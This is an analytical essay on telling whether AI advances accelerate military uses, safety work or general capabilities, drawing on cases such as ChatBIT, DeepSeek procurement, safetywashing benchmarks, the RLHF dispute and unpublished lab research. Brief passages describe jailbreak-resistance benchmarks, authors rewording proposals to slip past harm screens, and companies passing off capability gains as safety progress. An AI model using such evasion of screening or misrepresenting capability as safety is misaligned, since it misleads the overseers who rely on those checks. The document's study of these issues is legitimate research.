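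The best evidence of military use of open AI models comes from journalists and analysts who read documents that military organizations had made public. The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Six researchers from three institutions built it by fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model that Meta released for download in July 2023. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA).

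The researchers revealed the link themselves in a June 2024 paper, 11 months after Llama 2 came out. The link would probably have taken years to appear in a patent. In another paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them once someone has downloaded the model.

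These papers are good evidence of reliance, because the authors named the model and said what they did with it, but weaker evidence that the military gained anything. The ChatBIT team trained its tool on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean." The team did not say whether the tool had entered service.

They are weaker still as evidence of acceleration. In the same month as Llama 2, the Chinese company Baichuan released a downloadable model the same size as the one behind ChatBIT. If Baichuan's model would have served the researchers equally well, Llama 2 accelerated ChatBIT by little or nothing. But Baichuan had borrowed from the design of Meta's first Llama model, so without that earlier release, the researchers might have waited longer for a suitable model.

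By 2025, Chinese military documents mostly named DeepSeek, a family of open models from a Chinese company. In October of that year, Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, in which a dozen tenders from PLA bodies indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts.

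Each kind of document reveals a different stage of a project.

| Military use | Model | Trace that revealed it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, an intelligence tool | Llama 2 | Research paper | Whether it entered service |
| Training for electronic warfare | Llama 2 | Research paper | Whether anyone used it outside research |
| Norinco's P60, a self-driving support vehicle | DeepSeek | The maker's public unveiling | What the model does in the vehicle |
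| Software for PLA units | DeepSeek | Procurement notices | How many of the tools suppliers delivered |
| Coordinating drone swarms against small aircraft | DeepSeek | Patent filing by Beihang University | Whether anyone built it |
| Target recognition from drones | YOLO | Research papers by European defence firms and others | Whether armies will adopt it |

None of these cases was found through download counts or declared base models, which cover far more models but seldom reveal a military purpose. Papers, patents and tenders usually have to include an explanation of what the system is for.

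Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle, in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model. A month is hardly enough time to design such a vehicle, so Norinco probably added the model to one that was already close to finished. In that case, DeepSeek may have improved the P60 without making it arrive any sooner.

The procurement figures also need a baseline. The platform that Cheung and Lau studied posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen over six months is roughly one in 100,000. A better comparison would use only notices for AI software. A count of twelve tenders for DeepSeek and one for Qwen shows a military preference only if civilian buyers chose DeepSeek less often. DeepSeek was very popular throughout China in 2025, and civilian agencies may have favoured it just as strongly.

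DeepSeek may have accelerated Chinese uses more than foreign ones, but not necessarily Chinese military uses more than civilian ones. PLA researchers credit it with reducing the computing power that advanced reasoning requires, which lets them run it on less advanced Chinese chips. Under the formula in the previous section, an efficient model saves the most time for users who cannot quickly get more computing. Those users would include Chinese civilian companies as well as the military, because U.S. export controls restricted the chips that both could buy.

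PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some report that its compact version sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including overly aggressive choices of targets. Chinese police forces are also trying it, but Cheung and Lau say the police mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Counting every tender or pilot project as one military or police use would give a report-writing assistant the same weight as a system that selects targets.

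Closed models leave a different kind of trace, because the company running the model can see what people ask it to do. In September 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were trying to use its model Claude for dangerous research on making viruses spread more easily and evade immunity. The experiments were to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for sensitive biology.

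Meta could not have found such users from Llama downloads, because people can run a downloaded model on their own computers. Anthropic's records can show both the user and the purpose, but outsiders see only the cases the company publishes. Comparing five disclosed cases for Claude with dozens of tenders for DeepSeek would therefore mostly show differences in how the two kinds of use become public.

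## Telling whether an advance speeds safety work or general capabilities

An analyst can count missile patents and car-camera patents separately, but safety and capability are harder to separate because one change to an AI model can improve both. A model that understands instructions better makes fewer accidental mistakes, but it is also more useful to somebody planning an attack. Research presented as safety work can therefore speed up general capabilities, such as reasoning and coding, and capabilities research can make models safer.

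*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term capabilities externality for an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. Work on truthfulness is one of its examples. Researchers can make a model more truthful either by making its answers more accurate, which also makes it more capable, or by making it more honest about what it believes. The paper recommends that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably leaving capabilities unchanged.

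A method that also speeds up general capabilities can still favour safety. If it brings a safety property forward by a year and general capabilities by a month, its differential acceleration is 11 months in favour of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika are stricter because they think extra capability can either help or harm safety, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. This reply is convincing for larger models, which companies will build anyway, but less so for a method that hardly anyone else is developing, because safety researchers may have to wait a long time for it.

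### Who builds on a safety result

One way to look for externalities is to examine the papers that cite a safety result. The analyst keeps those that use the result rather than just mention it, and labels what each one uses it for. A paper counts as a capabilities use if it uses the result to improve models' general performance. Not all papers outside safety research qualify, since a biologist might use the same result to study a model of proteins.

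*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures co-authorship between researchers, which doesn't show whether an advance speeds safety work or general capabilities. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one of the two fields. They chose not to use citations, which they consider a noisy signal of influence.

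Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within a single camp. The separate rates they give for each camp imply that this share would have been about 51% if the same researchers had paired up at random. The study can't show whether capabilities research uses safety results, because its filter removed 94% of papers, including almost all those that aimed to make models more capable.

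An analyst with citation data also needs to know how common safety papers are, which has changed quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). If 3% of an advance's citations in a given year came from safety papers, that would be six times safety papers' share of accepted papers in 2020 but less than half their share in 2025.

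The expected number of safety papers therefore depends on when the citations arrived. If $c_t$ papers cite an advance in year $t$, and $p_t$ is the safety share of all papers that year, the expected number is

$$E = \sum_t c_t\,p_t.$$

Suppose two advances each have 300 citing papers, 12 of them on safety.

| | Advance P | Advance Q |
|---|---|---|
| Citing papers in 2023 | 200 | 50 |
| Citing papers in 2024 | 50 | 50 |
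| Citing papers in 2025 | 50 | 200 |
| Safety papers among them | 12 | 12 |
| Expected safety papers | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Safety papers are over-represented among those citing P and under-represented among those citing Q. Applying the 2025 share to every year would instead give both advances an expected count of 19.2 safety papers and a ratio of 0.6.

An advance with a high ratio can still be used a lot for capabilities, because other papers outnumbered safety papers by about 15 to 1 in 2025. If one in five safety papers that year used a certain tool, and one in a hundred other papers used it to improve capabilities, there would be 256 safety uses and 189 capabilities uses. The tool would be 20 times as common in safety research, but capabilities would account for more than two-fifths of these uses.

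All these figures depend on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro defined it narrowly, as aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and left out the reliability of ordinary ones. Even so, 398 of their 2,182 safety papers (18%) are about alignment training, which many critics would call capabilities research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and listed work on training language models with human feedback among the field's influential contributions. An analyst who accepts such work as safety research may also count a paper that uses human feedback to build a better commercial chatbot as a safety use.

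### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Benchmark scores, which compare models on a standard set of questions or tasks, provide evidence that does not depend on citations. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" in their paper of the same name.

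To find out which benchmarks were open to it, the team compared 26 chat models in four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.
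3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If benchmark $j$ has weight $w_j$, the capabilities score of model $i$ is $\sum_j B_{ij}w_j$.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

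A single score summarized the general benchmarks fairly well, accounting for 70.8% of the variation between chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is about as close to general capability as they are. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

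The table gives some of their results. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on a single general benchmark.

| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration of stated probabilities | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
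| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
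| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. When scores on a benchmark correlate strongly and negatively with capability, capability still largely determines the score, but a company cannot improve it just by building a more capable model. On the biological weapons test, for example, a more capable model tends to do worse unless its developer takes countermeasures.

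These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. Ren and colleagues point out that two older robustness tests may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but had since become nearly indistinguishable from it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations modeled on *Safetywashing*, found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. It did not recalculate the safety correlations for newer models.

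The sample is also too small to classify the borderline benchmarks. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%. Models from the same family resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Correlations of 80% or 90% are much safer to interpret.

### Training with and without a method

A correlation across models does not show what any one safety method did, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. The Brier score is a good example. It is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the correct answers, and it has two parts:

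$$\text{Brier score} = \text{squared calibration error} + \text{refinement term}.$$

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, which helps explain why more capable models have better Brier scores. But a researcher can also improve a model's Brier score by adjusting only its confidence, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the method doesn't advance general capabilities, even though the benchmark has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models.

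A training method that helps a model resist jailbreaks might also improve its reasoning, even though the two abilities have a weak negative correlation across models.

Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can avoid this problem by holding the model constant when they compare safety methods, but doubt that they will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular and a larger model offers an easy way to score higher. Researchers who first studied whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for general performance, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that correlate little with capability, although the correlation still doesn't measure any method's side effect on general capabilities.

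The direct test is an ablation, in which the researcher trains a model with and without the method and scores both versions on safety and general capabilities benchmarks. Repeating the training from several random starting points shows how much the scores vary by chance. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both effects in this way, and they use the detection of unusual inputs to show that safety can improve without general capabilities improving. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

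When a method improves both, the researcher can estimate how much of the safety gain would normally come with the extra capability. If the method raises the safety score by $\Delta S$ and the capabilities score by $\Delta C$, and each point of capability usually comes with $\beta$ points of safety, the remainder is

$$\Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C.$$

For example, suppose a method adds 6 points of safety and 2 of capability, and each capability point usually comes with 2 points of safety ($\beta = 2$). The capability gain would account for 4 of the 6 safety points, and the other 2 would be progress beyond the usual trend. This estimate still relies partly on correlation, because $\beta$ comes from comparing different models.

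An analyst can also convert the capability gain into time. If the gain equals that from 20% more computing, and a laboratory's computing grows fourfold each year, the method brought the laboratory's capabilities forward by about 1.6 months. The safety gain is harder to convert. If larger models don't become more resistant to jailbreaks, the analyst can't use growth in computing to estimate when the same resistance would have arrived, and has to estimate how soon other safety researchers would have found an equally good method.

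### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known disputed case. People compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. A simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

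Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a first step towards harder safety methods, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems' work. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defends that decision by arguing that researchers learn more about a basic method's failures by building it than by speculating, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thinks the work sped up capabilities only slightly, because imitation worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

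A commenter on the essay thinks the effect was far larger. In their view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and it removed an obstacle to selling language models. ChatGPT, they argue, then set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. They add that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with an RLHF system by then, and it had many of the same people.

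Christiano gives more of the credit for ChatGPT's success to its training as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, to a release that made it much easier to try, and to progress since GPT-3 that the public had not yet noticed. After the critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. That estimate is for the whole product, so RLHF's share would be smaller.

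The commenters found two imperfect comparisons of models trained with and without RLHF. One is between OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning. Christiano describes the difference in quality as modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two. Text-davinci-002 was also trained on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison at best isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback.

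The critic gave the example of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and considered it too unreliable to be a viable product. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, its failure would suggest that RLHF was commercially essential, but another commenter had only guessed that it was trained that way.

Another critic argues that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the original work's safety benefits disappear along with its harms. Christiano replies that getting RLHF sooner still matters. The original work can have brought the benefits or the harms forward only by the time another team would have taken to produce its own version. Within that limit, it could still have favoured safety if safety researchers had an immediate use for it and companies did not.

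The total number of papers citing RLHF cannot settle the dispute, because both sides would expect it to be large. Other records could help.

| Evidence | Prediction from Christiano's view | Prediction from the critics' view |
|---|---|---|
| Code and papers from before ChatGPT | Teams with no link to OpenAI's were already developing RLHF or close substitutes | Most working systems trace back to the same few people |
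| Versions of one base model with and without RLHF | Similar scores and similar numbers of users | Users strongly prefer the RLHF version |
| Papers that use RLHF | Many develop harder safety methods from it | Most aim at more useful general assistants |

Christiano expected RLHF to become more important commercially over time, so its widespread use in later products would not be evidence against his view. Records from 2020 to 2022 would be more informative, but companies did much of the relevant work in private.

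### Whether to publish interpretability research

A similar argument arose over interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers hope to use it to detect deception or other dangerous behaviour in a model, but understanding how a model works may also help people improve its performance.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a real example of architecture research drawing on interpretability work. In December 2022, the developers of H3, an architecture meant to handle longer texts, proposed it as a replacement for attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others in a text. Part of the H3 paper drew on Anthropic's interpretability research into induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen. The developers of Hyena, which built on H3, also thanked interpretability researchers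 for inspiration.

These acknowledgements are better evidence of reliance than ordinary citations, but they do not show how much later H3 would have appeared without the work on induction heads. One commenter replied that no capability gain credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models. That was reasonable at the time, but the commenter could not yet account for later architectures that might build on H3.

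By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It counts informal analysis by model developers as interpretability. This may explain much of the disagreement, since a broader definition will include more capability gains.

In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, supporters of publication argue that sharing results helps interpretability more in relative terms, because far fewer people work on it than on capabilities. Opponents in the H3 discussion argue that the larger capabilities field has more people ready to exploit any result. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends not only on the number of researchers but also on how much each group needs the result and how easily it could find a substitute.

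A harder objection is that the two kinds of progress may be inseparable. One commenter expects an insight into neural networks to help people control them about as much as it helps people improve them, and doubts that anyone could identify the exceptions in advance. On this view, interpretability has had no large externalities so far because it is not yet very good. If the commenter is right, a record of harmless publications is weak evidence of what would happen after a major breakthrough.

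Another commenter thinks publication is worth the risk even if it brings capabilities forward by six months, provided that everyone can then look inside their models with good tools. For publication to favour safety, it would have to bring those tools forward by more than six months. The commenter is optimistic because software improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and make small changes, which secrecy would prevent. This argument is weaker if the main obstacle is a single theoretical insight that a small group could find and share privately. If interpretability depends on widely used tools, code repositories should offer some evidence of whether the people who load those tools are checking models for dangerous behaviour or trying to improve their performance.

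## Using the measurements to choose research

People choosing research to do or fund want to know what an advance will accelerate before anyone makes it. The studies described so far all concern advances that already exist. Using their results to choose new research requires assuming that the next advance will resemble earlier ones and judging which uses should come first.

### Differential technology development and its critics

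Differential technology development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink and colleagues later adapted it for funders, regulators and companies.

In a chapter partly based on their paper, Anders Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for fossil fuel power plants. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do in cars. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does in place of fossil fuels.

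Following the principle requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks foresight works best when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, which include much of machine learning.

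Even experts who are looking for military uses can miss them. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to block publication of his work, and American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that the category is clear enough to be useful. He points out that Bostrom's original paper listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that reduce risk, and many people would now call both dangerous. A country with a missile shield, which sounds defensive, may be more willing to strike first. Nielsen has no such doubts about mature technologies like aircraft safety engineering, but he worries about new ones, where funders most want guidance and could end up causing more problems than they solve.

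A precise measurement would not remove this difficulty. An analyst might find that an advance sped up the development of missile shields by two years and missiles by one, and still not know whether it made war less likely.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* adds that the same defence can help in one conflict and hurt in another. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders to keep out one neighbour's army. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that risk, which makes an attack more attractive.

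These objections are a good reason to measure narrow uses, such as "faster vaccine production", and to argue separately about whether each one reduces risk. Nielsen suggests reassessing technologies regularly, getting independent evaluations from different kinds of people, and surveying the past for technologies with surprising consequences. Studies that trace old advances can contribute to these surveys.

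### From old advances to a new one

YOLO's patents are evidence about next year's detector only if YOLO and the new detector belong to a class of advances that people use in similar ways. Choosing that class is partly a matter of judgement. A new detector that fits on a small drone is an object detector, a method for saving computing power, and perhaps a model that anyone can download. Each of these classes has a different history of military use, so the analyst should choose one before looking at the results.

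Averages for a class are also much more certain than predictions for one member. Suppose 25 past detectors had an average military share of 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the average is $8/\sqrt{25}$, or 1.6 points. The standard error for predicting the next detector's share is

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}.$$

The class average is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, but the figure for the next detector could easily be 2% or 18%. Studying 100 detectors would halve the uncertainty about the average but barely change the uncertainty about the next detector. So past data are more useful to a funder choosing between two research programmes than to a reviewer judging a single paper.

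A class can also go out of date. If armies used efficient models mainly because they were short of chips, the history of those models will be a poor guide once chips are plentiful. An advance unlike anything before it doesn't belong to any class.

### Predicting use from early citations

Medicine offers the best precedent for early prediction. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it 22 numbers for each paper: the paper's citation rate, six describing its subject, and 15 summarizing the subjects of the papers that cited it.

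With only the first two years of citations, the model was right about 84% of papers, compared with 19% by chance. That comparison makes the model look better than it was, because the 19% appears to be the share of papers that received a clinical citation. If so, predicting "no" for every paper would have been right 81% of the time.

The F1 score of 0.56 is more informative. It combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Together with the other two figures, it implies that the model found about 54% of the papers that later received a clinical citation, and that about 59% of the papers it picked out received one. These results are still useful. In a separate comparison, using all the data available in late 2014, the model had an F1 score of 0.68 and expert reviewers had 0.52. But the experts had rated each paper's likely benefit to human health, which is a slightly different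 question.

Most of the information came from the citing papers. A version of the model that used only the paper's subject had an F1 score of 0.36, compared with 0.68 for one that used every citation to date. Hutchins and colleagues call their predictions "lagging indicators" because the model can't work until other scientists have published papers that cite the research.

Later work suggests the text of a paper can replace some of that waiting. Nelson, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, used titles, abstracts and details such as the authors and journal to predict whether patents would cite a medical paper. They measured how often the model ranked a paper with a patent citation above one without, where guessing would score 0.5. The full model scored 0.918, compared with 0.756 for yearly citation counts alone. Without data on the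 paper's own citations, the model still scored 0.881.

Part of that success may come from telling fields apart, since patents cite pharmacology far more than nursing. Predictions within a narrow field are harder. For guidelines and policy documents, Nelson and colleagues' model scored 0.915 across medicine, but the best model in *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?* scored 0.71 on papers from three headache journals. An AI conference would face this harder problem because all its submissions come from one field.

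A model that predicted harm would be harder to train than these models, because clinical trials are public, numerous and easy to recognize, while people who misuse research seldom publish or cite it. A model trained on recorded harms would learn to predict which harms get recorded. Its training examples would also be old. Hutchins and colleagues trained on papers at least five years old, to give clinical citations time to appear. If a model for AI research were trained that way at the end of 2026, its training data would include no papers published since ChatGPT's release.

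Harmful uses are also much rarer than clinical citations. If the clinical model's error rates stayed the same but only 1% of papers led to the harm in question, about 6% of its warnings would be correct. Even a correct warning would only predict that a harmful use will be linked to the paper, and that use might have arrived just as soon without it.

### When a warning should change the choice

A weak signal can still be worth having. Suppose that 10% of the lines of work a funder is considering are disproportionately harmful, and that a screen flags 60% of these and 20% of the rest. Among 100 lines of work, it flags 6 of the 10 harmful ones and 18 of the 90 others. The probability that a flagged line is harmful is therefore

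$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 25\%.$$

For an unflagged line, it is 4 in 76, or about 5%. These error rates are illustrative. Real screens, such as the one Sharma and colleagues built for biology preprints, often have no measured catch rate.

Three-quarters of the flagged lines are harmless, so whether to drop them depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefit. Suppose every line of work brings 10 units of benefit, and a harmful one also does 60 units of harm. Funding all 100 lines gives 1,000 units of benefit and 600 of harm, a net gain of 400. Dropping the 24 flagged lines leaves 760 of benefit and 240 of harm, a net gain of 520. If a harmful line did only 30 units of harm, the net gain would be 700 from funding everything and 640 from dropping the flagged lines, so the funder would do better to ignore the flags.

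With these error rates, the funder should stop a flagged line of work only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. If the harm is between ten and 19 times the benefit, the funder should reject work it hasn't screened but go ahead if the screen gives a clean result. If the harm is more than 19 times the benefit, the funder should reject the work even after a clean result.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else would do the work. Let $p$ be the probability that the line is harmful, $B$ its benefit and $H$ its harm. If the funder drops it, society loses a fraction $b$ of the benefit and avoids a fraction $h$ of the harm, because other people may supply the rest. Dropping it is better when

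$$p > \frac{bB}{hH}.$$

The table applies this to the example with 10 units of benefit and 60 of harm.

| What other people would do | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Drop if the probability of harm exceeds | Choice after a flag (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 17% | Drop |
| Replace half of every use | 50% | 50% | 17% | Drop |
| Replace most of the harmful uses but half of the good ones | 50% | 20% | 42% | Continue |
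| Replace most of the good uses but half of the harmful ones | 20% | 50% | 7% | Drop |

Researchers often defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, but this helps their case only if harmful users could find a substitute more easily than other users could. If substitutes are equally available for good and harmful uses, the project's effect on both shrinks by the same proportion and the threshold stays where it was. The project also becomes less valuable compared with one that nobody else would take on. When two teams are close to the same result, the time between their discoveries limits how much either one can add.

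A flag can also lead to a less drastic step than dropping the work, such as an expert review. If the expert confirms 80% of the harmful lines of research among those flagged and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, a line flagged by both the screen and the expert has a 73% chance of being harmful. The expert review adds less if it is based on the same abstract as the screen and repeats the same mistakes.

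Another problem, which Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse, arises when separate groups act on separate evidence. Suppose ten groups could each publish the same harmful result, and each independently runs a screen with a 60% chance of detecting the harm. The chance that all ten receive a warning is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so at least one group will almost certainly get no warning and see no reason to withhold the result. Pooling the evidence would help, but if Kwon is right about how much dual-use research happens abroad, no single government could require it.

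The same logic is encouraging for protective research. If ten funders separately assess a new vaccine method and nine wrongly reject it, the tenth can still fund it.

### Evidence that arrives late, and authors who adapt

Sandberg also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can influence a technology most when it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is hard to change. Patent citations are a slow way to learn those effects, since the medical papers that Nelson and colleagues studied received their first one after an average of 4.7 years. Even the two years that Hutchins and colleagues needed is a long time in AI. If progress has doubled in speed, as much changes in two years now as changed in four years before.

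Authors can respond to a measure much faster. Kalluri and colleagues found that computer-vision researchers already describe people as "objects", even with no penalty to avoid. If a conference started rejecting papers that its software labelled as surveillance, authors would soon learn which words to leave out. In the funding example, suppose careful wording hides half of the harmful lines that the screen would have caught. The catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and a flag then raises the probability of harm from 10% to only 14%. The screen would still flag as many harmless lines as before, unless their authors reworded their proposals too.

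Rewards also distort how people describe their research. If funders pay more for defensive work, applicants will call their projects defensive, just as a company can present a larger model's higher benchmark scores as progress on safety.

Some records are harder for an author to manipulate than an abstract. Authors have little control over who cites them, and in Hutchins and colleagues' model the citing papers mattered more than the paper itself. Hiding a model's ancestry by changing its weights takes more skill than renaming the model. But these records appear later than the abstract, so a funder who wants more reliable evidence has to wait for it.

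### Research that nobody publishes

The most consequential AI research may leave no public traces. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, shows what it takes to study such work. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

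METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. When the benchmark analysis included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times as fast, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

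Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. By acting on its own judgement about differential acceleration, the company kept others from measuring it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

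Access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report helped METR review the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not have found reason for that doubt in a count of papers and patents. But even METR's data measure the pace of a whole company and do not identify which advances were responsible for it.

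A second case involves discoveries that are too dangerous to publish. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the U.S. government but were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore have no paper to cite and cannot calculate the time between the two discoveries. The companies also have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

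Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research partly by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This amounts to claiming that $h$ in the decision above is small. Two separate discoveries within a few months give the claim some support, but they came from two of the companies with the most capable models, and an adversary with weaker models might have needed much longer.

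The protective effect is easier to see. Both companies brought forward their move to newer encryption standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Those standards already existed because cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, and Sandberg gives this preparation as a clear example of differential technology development. The standards rely on different mathematics, so they also avoid the newly found weaknesses. Attackers would probably keep their uses of the discoveries secret, so a public tally would include almost only defensive ones, whatever the true balance.

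### Decisions that suit the data

The data are most useful when mistakes are cheap and the decision can wait for the evidence, or when many cases can be averaged.

| Decision | When the evidence arrives | Cost of a false alarm | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uploaded models a moderator should inspect | Days | A few minutes' work | Good |
| Whether a funder's past grants favoured one kind of use | Already available for older grants | An unnecessary inquiry | Good |
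| Which defences to pay for | Often before the threat is widespread | A defence that few people need | Moderate |
| Whether to accept one paper | Usually years too late | A lost or delayed result | Poor |
| Whether to pursue something unprecedented | After the work is done | Possibly a major benefit | Very poor |

A site like Hugging Face can see new variants of a model within days of the model's release. If a quarter of the site's flags are correct, a moderator has to inspect about four flagged models to find one that breaks the rules. The moderator can also restore a model removed by mistake. Because uploaders rename banned models, the site would also need to compare new files with those it has already removed.

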